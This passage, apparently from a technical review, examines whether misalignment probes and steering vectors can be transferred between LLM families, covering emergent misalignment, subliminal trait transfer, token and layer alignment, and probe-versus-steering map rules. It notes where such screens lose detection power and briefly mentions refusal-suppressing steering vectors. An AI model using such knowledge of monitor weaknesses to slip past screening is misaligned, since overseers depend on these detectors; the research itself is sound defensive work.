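At the middle layer, the rotated vector made the intended word the most likely of 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases, close to the 98.2% for the target's own vector. A general linear map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate, did only slightly better on side effects.

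The results for vision models are more mixed. Murphy and Brostow took a vector for replacing one object with another from a language model and added it to the image activations of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. It named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when they used its own vector. But Qwen3-VL-2B had also trained on text. A harder test used 19 image classifiers that had not. Vectors from language models raised the intended class's score by 3.10 nats on average, compared with 0.06 for a shuffled rotation and 13.5 for the classifier's own vector. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes. The claim that models agree up to a rotation is therefore well supported for words in language models but only partly true between language models and image classifiers.

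Angles are worth comparing because of the normalisation step. Murphy and Brostow prove that, besides the rotations described earlier, RMSNorm allows a model's axes to be scaled only uniformly, so the angles within each model are fixed. This doesn't guarantee that two models differ only by a rotation, which would require the dot products between their word vectors to match up to scale. They match only roughly. After the best rotation, the similarity between two language models was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect fit, while shuffled word pairs reached 0.40.

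In an experiment closer to misalignment, Murphy and Brostow computed contrast directions for seven character traits from the replies of instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They carried each direction to the other models with a rotation fitted on the activations of 6,000 words, none of them trait words. Across 12 source–target pairs, the carried directions had 0.57 times the effect of the target model's own directions (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). So at least some directions for behaviour match across families, though less closely than those for single words. Murphy and Brostow give no shuffled or random baseline for this experiment, and none of the models had been fine-tuned to misbehave.

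### Why shared neighbours don't imply shared shifts

Two models can agree perfectly on neighbours and still move in unrelated directions during fine-tuning. Suppose two models of width 3 give every text exactly the same activation. After both train on the same harmful data, every activation in the first model has moved by $(2,\ 0,\ 0)$ and every activation in the second by $(0,\ 2,\ 0)$. The distance between two texts $x$ and $y$ within a model does not change, because the shift $s$ cancels:

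$$(x+s)-(y+s) = x-y.$$

The neighbour lists are the same as before, so the two models' lists still match completely. But the models' shift directions are perpendicular, and a probe along the first model's shift gives the second model and its misaligned derivative the same score. Real fine-tuning moves some texts more than others, but the shift direction is the average movement, and a movement common to all texts does not change the distances between them.

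Models with matching concept directions can still shift differently during fine-tuning. In Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, both copies of the Qwen model started with identical concept directions, but one moved towards misalignment and the other slightly away from it. If the training method can make this much difference within one model, a match between Qwen and Llama before fine-tuning isn't enough to predict how each will move.

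If fine-tuning mainly strengthened a character that the base model already represents, models with matching concept directions would shift in matching ways. Nadaf's role-play directions only partly support that premise, since removing them from a misaligned Qwen derivative left most of the misalignment in place. If the same holds in other families, a character direction transferred from one model to another might capture only part of what fine-tuning changes.

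### The same training, similar behaviour

Turner, Soligo and their co-authors reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment recurs in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. This fits the idea that harmful data moves all of them along matching directions, but different internal changes can produce the same answers. In the Llama fine-tunes described earlier, vectors almost perpendicular to a model's own misalignment direction still made it misbehave. Testing the idea requires comparing the models' shift directions, which can only be done with a fitted map between the models or a set of shared reference prompts.

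Models also differ in how they respond to the same fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families on insecure code, and compared each with a control version fine-tuned on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than their controls in both training runs. Three others, including Llama-3.1-70B, were significantly more misaligned in one run.

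Training on insecure code probably accounts for much of the gap between these results and those of Turner and colleagues, who used harmful advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical fine-tuning but never after training on insecure code. Timing also matters, because in most of the runs that became misaligned, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. Two families fine-tuned on the same data for the same number of steps may therefore be at different stages, and if one lacks the direction, it may simply not have become misaligned yet.

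### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is evidence that some of what fine-tuning changes is specific to one base model. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's text, even though the text is unrelated to the trait. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with number sequences, this transfer mostly required the two models to share initial weights. Their theoretical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues similarly that a student can infer the preference from the numbers only if it shares the internal structures that turn a preference into slightly different numbers.

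Skill transfer follows the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base, trained on these answers, improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points when training updated only the attention layers of both models. A student based on Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from an ordinary teacher.

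A failure of subliminal learning between families is hard to interpret because subliminal learning also fails within some models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, even though teacher and student were the same model. In Qwen, one student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with an empty system prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that Llama-3 students barely changed, although an optimisation method could approximately recover the teacher's hidden prompt from the training data, so the data contained a signal that the students did not learn.

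Transfer does not require shared initial weights, according to the most systematic study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). It separately varied the initial weights, training data, size and design of small models. Teacher models that had learned to prefer an animal wrote number sequences to train student models. The table shows the number of runs in which a student preferred the animal more than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those runs.

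| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia-160M, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia-160M, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo-1B model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo-1B, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
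| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was far more common than expected by chance, but much weaker than transfer within one model. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A shared base therefore makes this kind of transfer much easier but is not strictly required.

The advantage of sharing a base model largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its text. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with no consistent benefit from sharing a base. But those probabilities include one for the name of the teacher's preferred animal, even where the text never mentions it. In a version of the method that used only the teacher's most likely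 tokens, removing animal names from the training signal left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model. A preference can therefore pass between models through their shared vocabulary, even if their internal directions don't match.

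## Matching texts, tokens and layers between two models

To fit a map between a Qwen model and a Llama model, a researcher needs pairs of activations, one from each model, that represent the same thing. Murphy and Brostow could match their vectors by word because each vector belonged to a single word. Activations from running text have no such labels, so the researcher has to decide which tokens correspond and then which layers to compare.

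### One sentence in two tokenizers

The tokenizers of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 split most common English words the same way, but Llama 3 puts up to three digits in a token, while Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own. The sentence "She was born in 1989." becomes eight tokens in Llama 3 and ten in Qwen2.5.

| Position | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | She, was, born, in | She, was, born, in |
| 5 | (space) | (space) |
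| 6 | 198 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | . | 8 |
| 9 | | 9 |
| 10 | | . |

Pairing tokens by position goes wrong from the sixth token on. Both tokens at position 7 are "9", but Llama's is the last digit of the year and Qwen's is the second. Any text after this sentence would be misaligned by two positions. Llama 3 also normally puts a start marker before the text, which moves all its tokens one position later, while Qwen2.5 does not.

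Model families share much of their vocabulary. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) divides the number of tokens two tokenizers share by the number that appear in either vocabulary, and often finds an overlap above 60%. Tokenizers can also produce similar token counts for the same text. In *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary of features for several models, the average passage has 374 tokens in Qwen3, 364 in Llama, 369 in OLMo-2 and 367 in Gemma. But a single number or rare name can misalign every later token if one tokenizer splits it into more tokens than the other.

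### Pairing the activations

The simplest remedy is to use only the last token of each text. A language model computes each activation from the current token and the ones before it, so only the last activation can reflect the whole text. *Command-V* (2025), a method for moving fine-tuned behaviour between models, uses the last token of each of 1,030 varied prompts. But each text then yields only one pair of activations. A linear map from a model of width 2,048 has 2,048 weights for every entry it predicts, so 1,030 pairs can't determine the map, and it may fit those pairs perfectly but predict activations on new texts badly. The last token of a prompt also comes before the answer, so its activation is at best a weak indication of what the model will write.

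Averaging over a response, as the contrast direction does, includes the whole answer but loses the order of the words. One harmful sentence in a long harmless answer also barely changes the average. The same text has a different weight in each model's average because the tokenizers split it differently. In the example, the year makes up 25% of Llama's tokens and 40% of Qwen's.

Researchers get many pairs from each text by matching tokens by the characters they cover. *CSD* (2026), a method for training one model on another's predictions, does this in one pass through both token sequences. A chunk begins where a token from each model starts at the same character, and it grows until the tokens also end at the same character. In the example, Llama's "198" and Qwen's "1" both start at character 17, but "198" ends at character 19. Adding Qwen's "9" and "8" brings both sides to character 19, so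 the chunk matches one Llama token with three Qwen tokens. The final "9" and the full stop then match one to one.

Qwen's three activations still have to be reduced to one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) averages them, while *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) keeps only the last. The average includes the activation at "1", which doesn't reflect the later digits. At the last token, "8", Qwen has processed the same text as Llama has at "198", so the last token seems the better match, though its activation may lack information that Qwen stores at the earlier digits.

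Matching by characters works for nearly all text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports success on 992 of 1,000 samples for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Failures in *SharedSAE* include phrases in Khmer, Hebrew and Lao, because some tokenizers split a single character of these scripts into several tokens. If the procedure finds no match within 16 tokens, it drops the rest of the passage. The remaining pairs will contain little text in these scripts, so a screen that relies on a map fitted on those pairs may be less reliable for such text.

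Two tokenizers' tokens for the same word can also start at different characters if one attaches the preceding space to the word and the other keeps it separate. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) handles this by tokenizing the text one word at a time. If the result differs from the normal tokenization, it keeps only the part before the first difference. *SharedSAE* instead ignores differences in spacing and capitalization when it compares tokens. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) aligns two versions of a text using the fewest single-byte edits that turn one into the other.

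Even when both models have read exactly the same characters, their next tokens can differ. After the space in the example, Llama has to predict "198" and Qwen only "1". Activations in late layers largely reflect the next token, so they may differ here even if both models represent the sentence in the same way.

The choice of pairs should also suit the direction. Syed's shift directions come from the last prompt token, so a map fitted on last prompt tokens fits them well. For contrast directions, a linear map can be fitted on single tokens, because mapping a response's average gives the same result as averaging the mapped activations:

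$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(Wh_t+b) = W\bar h+b.$$

A nonlinear map has no such guarantee.

### Chat templates and altered vocabularies

Instruction-tuned models take input formatted with a chat template, which wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking. These tokens differ between families, so matching by characters can't pair them. Templates can also add text, so the same question has different text around it in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. If the user supplies no system prompt, Qwen2.5's template inserts one that introduces the model as Qwen, and Llama 3.1's inserts a knowledge cutoff and a current date. Gemma 2's template has no system role.

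A researcher can reduce the difference by setting the same system prompt wherever the template allows it and by pairing only tokens inside the user's message or the response. The last prompt token is an exception. It usually belongs to the template (for example, it may be the line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn), but it is reasonable to pair because it has the same role in every family, even though the markers before it differ.

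A derivative can also tokenize text differently from its own base model, because developers sometimes add tokens for a new chat format or another language. An extra padding token doesn't affect ordinary text, but a new token for a whole word replaces the pieces that the base model would use, and the shift direction then includes the effect of the new split. Researchers can detect this by running the screening prompts through both tokenizers and comparing the text of the tokens rather than their ID numbers, which may have changed. Where the splits differ, they can match by characters, or feed both models the base model's tokens if the derivative still has them.

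### Separating the tokenizer from the family

There seems to be no published measurement of how much a difference in tokenizer, apart from other differences between families, weakens the transfer of activations or misalignment directions. This is hard to measure with public models because, as *TokenPrint* (2026) notes, models of the same lineage generally share a tokenizer. *TokenPrint* traces a model's origins from a fingerprint based on tokens. Among 16 Qwen models with the same core vocabulary, its fingerprints still separated Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and R1-Qwen models with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair from the same lineage scores above a randomly chosen pair from different lineages, and 0.5 is guessing. The tokenizer therefore doesn't explain all the similarity within a lineage, but these fingerprints don't measure activations.

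The choice of tokenizer can determine whether a model learns a feature. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two tokenizers in an experiment on adding six-digit numbers. The model learned features for the remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, as Llama 3's does, but it learned none of them when most numbers were single tokens. No map could transfer a direction for such a feature to a model that lacks it. Misalignment probably depends much less on how a tokenizer splits digits, so this result is better evidence that transfer can fail this way than that it will.

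Two papers make better tests possible. *TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers and start with the same embeddings for shared tokens. Fitting maps between these models would measure the tokenizer's effect directly. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) holds the model fixed, splits each of 1,000 common English words in 50 random ways, and measures how far the activation at the word's last token moves. The same method could measure how much a misalignment probe's score depends on the split.

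### Choosing the layer

Suppose a direction comes from layer 20 of a 28-layer Qwen model and we want the matching layer in a 16-layer Llama model. Matching by relative depth gives $20 \times 16/28 \approx 11.4$, which rounds to layer 11. Layer 20 is eight layers before the Qwen's last, so counting back from the output gives layer 8 in the Llama. The two results differ by three layers out of 16, and counting back also leaves the Qwen's first 12 layers without a counterpart.

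Researchers can instead choose layers from data, for example by comparing every pair of layers and picking the one with the highest CKA score. Choosing layers by prediction error can give poor results. When *Command-V* matched layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B by lowest squared error, it overwhelmingly chose the earliest layers available, and the behaviour transferred poorly. A likely reason is that activations tend to grow with depth, so errors in early layers are small in absolute terms even when the map is bad.

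Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, drop the assumption that each layer has one counterpart. Their method, MATCHA, predicts every layer of an output model from a weighted mixture of all the layers of an input model. Let $X$ hold the input model's activations for one prompt, with one row per layer. MATCHA computes

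$$\alpha(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad Z=\alpha(X)\,X\,W,\qquad \hat Y=Z+\mathrm{FF}(Z).$$

$Q$ has one learned vector of length $d$ for each output layer, and $XW_K$ has one for each input layer. Their dot products score every pair of input and output layers, and the softmax turns each output layer's scores into positive weights, $\alpha$, that sum to 1. Output layer 10 might draw 20% from input layer 16, 50% from layer 17 and 30% from layer 18. The matrix $W$ then converts the mixture to the output model's width, and a small feed-forward network, $\mathrm{FF}$, corrects the result. The weights can change from prompt to prompt. Under mild conditions, they can come arbitrarily close to any fixed rule for matching layers, including matching by relative depth.

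The experiments cover all 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models: Llama at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Gemma 2 at 2 billion. For each pair, Sudakov and colleagues trained a map on the last prompt tokens from LIMA, a set of 1,030 training conversations. They kept part of the set for validation. They also rescaled each layer's activations so that layers with large values would not dominate training.

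They then tested the maps by retrieval on LIMA's 300 test prompts. For each prompt, a map uses the input model's activations to predict the output model's activations. The test finds the output model's real activations closest to this prediction and counts a hit if they come from the same prompt. Recall at 1 is the share of hits, and guessing among 300 prompts would give about 0.003.

| Method | Equal depth (6 pairs) | Deeper to shallower (18 pairs) | Shallower to deeper (18 pairs) |
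|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Command-V | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| CKA weights | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Counting back from the output | 0.716 | 0.759 | not applicable |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

Optimal transport looks for the matching of features and layers with the smallest total mismatch. The rows for CKA, counting back and relative depth use the same training procedure as MATCHA and differ only in the layer weights. Sudakov and colleagues call the equal-depth pairs comparable in size. These pairs are made up of three 28-layer models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

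Most of MATCHA's lead over *Command-V* comes from how it converts features, not from how it matches layers. *Command-V* and the relative-depth baseline both match layers by relative depth, but *Command-V* fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, while the baseline trains one shared conversion with the feed-forward correction. *Command-V* scores 0.541 and the baseline scores 0.727, a difference that accounts for almost two-thirds of MATCHA's total gain of 0.292. Separate regressions can still work well between related models, and *Command-V* reached 0.904 from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B.

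The remaining gain, from 0.727 to 0.833, comes from the layer weights and is well above the noise. In models of equal depth, relative depth and counting back both pair layers with the same number, so their scores of 0.727 and 0.716 suggest that a gap of 0.01 means little. The learned weights roughly follow relative depth but spread over a band of neighbouring layers, and allowing only one input layer per output layer made retrieval substantially worse. A mixture of neighbouring layers may simply contain more information than any one of them, so this doesn't prove that a Llama layer performs the functions of several Qwen layers.

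It is less clear that the weights need to change with the prompt. A version of MATCHA with the weights fixed at their average had the lowest prediction error in 21 of the 42 pairs, against 15 for the full method. However, the fixed-weight version failed badly in some pairs, and its results there varied widely between training runs.

### Carrying a hallucination probe

Sudakov and colleagues also tested whether the maps let a probe trained on one model work on another. They trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, then mapped a target model's activations into the source model's space and applied the source model's probe. With MATCHA, the average AUROC was 0.683 for models of equal depth, 0.658 when the target was deeper than the source and 0.693 when it was shallower. With relative depth, the averages were 0.646, 0.654 and 0.664, respectively. In a separate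 experiment, they used MATCHA to transfer steering vectors that suppress refusals, and the results varied widely between model pairs.

The paper reports probe results for individual pairs of models but does not average them by family. With the fixed-weight version of MATCHA, the AUROC averages 0.72 over the 12 pairs within a family and 0.66 over the 30 pairs across families. Gemma accounts for part of this gap, since pairs of a Llama and a Qwen average 0.67 and pairs that include Gemma average 0.63. Gemma also had lower retrieval scores.

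Retrieval accuracy is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. Optimal transport almost never retrieved the right prompt, yet its probe results for equal depth (0.642) nearly matched those of relative depth. *Command-V* retrieved the right prompt more than half the time but reached only 0.589. Retrieval depends on all the differences between prompts, while a probe needs the map to preserve only one direction.

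Even a probe that transfers successfully may measure little about the target model. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so a probe carried over from another model could beat guessing by recognising hard questions. A misalignment probe that responded only to the prompt would be useless for screening, because it would give harmless and harmful derivatives of a model the same score.

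## Linear maps: carrying a detector and carrying a steering vector

Once a researcher has paired up texts, tokens and layers, each text gives an activation $h_A$ in the source model and a matching activation $h_B$ in the target model. With enough pairs, it is easy to fit a linear map that predicts one from the other. Using that map to transfer a direction takes more care, because probes and steering vectors transform differently. One direction in a Qwen model can need two counterparts in a Gemma model, one for probing and one for steering, and swapping them can reduce a good probe to chance accuracy.

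### Fitting the map

The usual map is affine, meaning a matrix plus an offset:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

$M$ has one row for each entry of the target's activation and one column for each entry of the source's, so the widths can differ. The offset $b$ absorbs the difference between the models' average activations. Ridge regression picks the $M$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert M\rVert_F^2,$$

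where the sum runs over the texts $x$, and $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large entries, which keeps the map from fitting noise. The solution is

$$M = C_{BA}\,(C_{AA}+\alpha I)^{-1},\qquad b=\bar h_B - M\bar h_A.$$

Bars mark averages over the texts. $C_{AA}$ is the sum of $(h_A-\bar h_A)(h_A-\bar h_A)^\top$, and $C_{BA}$ is the sum of $(h_B-\bar h_B)(h_A-\bar h_A)^\top$. The formula contains no labels, so the texts can be neutral, such as Wikipedia sentences, and the same map can be used for every direction.

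The ridge penalty shrinks the map most along directions in which the fitting texts vary least. In one dimension, if the true slope is 1 and the source's squared deviations add up to $C$, ridge regression returns a slope of $C/(C+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=10$, the slope is 0.99 for $C=1{,}000$ and 0.09 for $C=1$. If Wikipedia sentences barely vary along a model's misalignment direction, a map fitted on them may carry little of that direction to the other model.

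The alternative is the orthogonal, or Procrustes, map $Q$ that Murphy and Brostow used for word vectors. The singular value decomposition $C_{BA} = USV^\top$ consists of a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation. The best $Q$ is $UV^\top$, which leaves out the stretches. It has less freedom to fit noise, but it can't correct for differences in how the two models scale the same features.

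A researcher can also fit a map in the other direction, $h_A \approx N h_B + c$. $N$ is generally not the inverse of $M$. If the models have different widths, $M$ has no inverse, and even when the widths match, noise makes $N$ differ from $M^{-1}$. For two scalar variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7, the best-fit slope is 0.7 in both directions, whereas the inverse of 0.7 is about 1.43.

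### Two rules for two uses

A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, since it takes an activation from $h_A$ to $h_A+\delta$. In the target, the mapped activation moves by

$$M(h_A+\delta)+b-(Mh_A+b)=M\delta.$$

The offset cancels, so the target's steering vector is $M\delta$. This is the forward rule.

A probe $w$ turns an activation into a score, $w^\top h_A$. The target model supplies only $h_B$, so the researcher estimates $h_A$ with the reverse map:

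$$w^\top h_A\approx w^\top(Nh_B+c)=(N^\top w)^\top h_B+w^\top c.$$

The probe for the target is therefore $N^\top w$, the source's probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. Sudakov and colleagues instead mapped the target's activations into the source's space and applied their original hallucination probes there. If the map is affine, the two methods give the same scores up to the constant $w^\top c$. The constant doesn't change rankings, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but a company that reuses the source's threshold has to add it to the scores from $N^\top w$.

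Suppose that the target keeps the source's first coordinate and multiplies the second by 10, so that $(x_1,\ x_2)$ becomes $(x_1,\ 10x_2)$. The source's probe is $(1,\ 1)$, which gives the score $x_1+x_2$. The reverse map divides the second coordinate by 10, so the target's probe is $(1,\ 0.1)$, and its score is

$$x_1+0.1\times 10x_2=x_1+x_2,$$

as it should be. The forward rule turns $(1,\ 1)$ into $(1,\ 10)$, which gives $x_1+100x_2$. The error can reverse a ranking. The source's probe scores the activation $(3,\ 1)$ at 4 and $(1,\ 2)$ at 3, but the wrongly carried probe gives them 103 and 201.

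For steering, $(1,\ 10)$ is correct, because adding $(1,\ 1)$ in the source raises both coordinates by 1, and the target represents a rise of 1 in the second coordinate as a rise of 10. A steering vector converts like a distance, where 1 metre becomes 10 decimetres, while a detector converts like a price per unit of length, where 1 euro per metre becomes 0.1 euros per decimetre.

The two rules agree when the map is a rotation. The reverse of a rotation $Q$ is its transpose $Q^\top$, so the probe rule gives

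$$(Q^\top)^\top w=Qw,$$

which is also the forward rule's result. A map that stretches every direction equally is harmless too, since the two rules then give vectors that differ only in length. The choice of rule matters when the map stretches some directions more than others.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had already stated both rules for pairs of models within one family. They trained the two maps together, with a penalty whenever a trip to the other model and back failed to return the original activation. Ridge regression fits each map separately, which gives the probe rule a useful interpretation. Written out, the carried probe is

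$$N^\top w=(C_{BB}+\alpha I)^{-1}C_{BA}\,w.$$

A ridge regression that predicts the source probe's scores from the target's activations on the same neutral texts gives exactly this result. A company with only one probe to carry could therefore fit those scores directly instead of fitting the full map.

### Why the best probe differs from the mean difference

Contrast and shift directions are both differences between means, and the misalignment research described so far mostly uses them unmodified, as probes as well as steering vectors. A mean difference is a natural steering vector because adding it moves a typical aligned activation to a typical misaligned one. But it can be a poor probe because it doesn't account for how much activations vary within each class.

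Suppose a model has width 2 and its misaligned activations average 1 higher on the first coordinate, so the mean difference is $(1,\ 0)$. Suppose also that text length, which is unrelated to misalignment, shifts both coordinates equally with a standard deviation of 3, and that each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the variation is normally distributed, the probe $(1,\ 0)$ has an AUROC of only 0.59, because the variation from text length is much larger than the difference between the classes. The probe $(1,\ -1)$ subtracts the second coordinate, which cancels the effect of length and raises the AUROC to 0.84. The second coordinate is unrelated to misalignment and helps only because it measures the effect of length.

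*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that such a disturbance, or distractor, largely determines the direction of the best weight vector. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) covers the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers read the weights of their classifiers as maps of brain activity.

If the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma_W$, the best linear probe is

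$$w=\Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference. The inverse reduces the weight of directions along which each class is widely spread. Multiplying this probe by the covariance of the activations recovers $\Delta\mu$ up to scale, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) applies that conversion to get from a classifier's weights back to the pattern behind them.

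Real models have thousands of dimensions and usually fewer labelled examples, so $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore used

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for the spread within classes, and a very large one gives the mean difference. Varying $\lambda$ could show where between these extremes a direction works best as a detector and where it works best as a steering vector.

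Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer about 44% of the way up, on two concepts. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 answers, labelled true or false, to the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. The probe scored the activation at the last token of each text. They measured steering by how much it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one or, for sentiment, of eight positive words relative to eight negative ones. They compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally, so that no direction could score better just by being applied more strongly.

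In every model, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. On truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. In the extreme case, Gemma, the mean difference was a poor probe for truthfulness (AUROC 0.596) and sentiment (0.631), but adding it still changed the model's behaviour.

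This split matters for misalignment directions. Li and colleagues used a mean difference to compute the direction for the Gemma-3-27B fine-tune they tested, and projections onto the model's own direction didn't track changes in harmfulness. Correcting for spread might have helped, but nobody seems to have tried it on that model.

### Both rules across three families

For each of the six ordered pairs of models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts, made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences that were each used in full and cut off halfway. They chose the penalty strength on another 3,200 texts, and fitted the maps without any text about truthfulness or sentiment. They then carried each model's probe and mean difference to the other two models and compared them with those models' own.

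A carried probe's score is the amount by which its AUROC exceeds 0.5, divided by the same amount for the target's own probe. If the target's own probe reaches 0.96 and the carried one reaches 0.87, the score is $0.37/0.46$, or about 80%. For steering, the score is the carried vector's effect divided by the effect of the target's own vector. The table gives both scores, with 1 meaning as good as the target's own direction, and includes the results of using the wrong rule.

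| Concept | Source → target | Probe, reverse map | Probe, forward map (wrong) | Probe, rotation | Steering, forward map | Steering, reverse map (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Truthfulness | Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
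| Truthfulness | Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment | Llama → Gemma | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment | Qwen → Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sentiment | Qwen → Gemma | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment | Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
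| Sentiment | Gemma → Qwen | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Under the correct rules, carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the target's above-chance AUROC, while carried mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. The probe did better in 11 of the 12 cases.

Probes carried into Gemma with the wrong rule fell to roughly chance accuracy. Those carried into Llama and Qwen lost much less, so a researcher who tested only those two might never notice the mistake. Gemma is sensitive because so much of its mean difference lies along directions that don't separate the classes. When Sadeghi and Becker carried a mean difference forward and used it as a probe, its accuracy had a 0.95 correlation with that of the target's own mean difference, which is close to chance in Gemma. The opposite mistake weakened steering, as Gemma's mean difference steered Llama and Qwen well under the forward rule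 but hardly at all under the probe rule.

For probes, the rotation did about as well as the ridge map in ten of the twelve cases and worse in the other two, which both carried sentiment into Gemma. So for these concepts, a map that can't stretch anything is often good enough for reading. Sadeghi and Becker did not use the rotation for steering. Murphy and Brostow did, with vectors for single words, and got strong results, but those vectors are an easier case than one for truthfulness.

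### How much a carried probe loses

The figure of 81 to 91% makes the loss look smaller than it is. AUROC can't exceed 1, so when two probes are both good, a large difference in how well they separate the classes produces only a small difference in AUROC. A better scale is $d'$, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations. For normally distributed scores with equal spread,

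$$d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Qwen's own truthfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.961, or a $d'$ of 2.49. The probe carried over from Llama keeps 81% of the above-chance part, which gives an AUROC of 0.873 and a $d'$ of 1.61. On this scale, it has kept only 65%.

That loss is large for a screen. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of negative cases, a probe with a $d'$ of 2.49 catches about 80% of positive cases, and one with a $d'$ of 1.61 catches about 49%. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1%, they catch about 56% and 24%.

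When separation was measured by $d'$, carried probes kept 65 to 79% of it and did better than carried steering vectors in 9 cases instead of 11. All three exceptions were for sentiment. The comparison is still approximate, because a probe's separation and a steering effect are different quantities.

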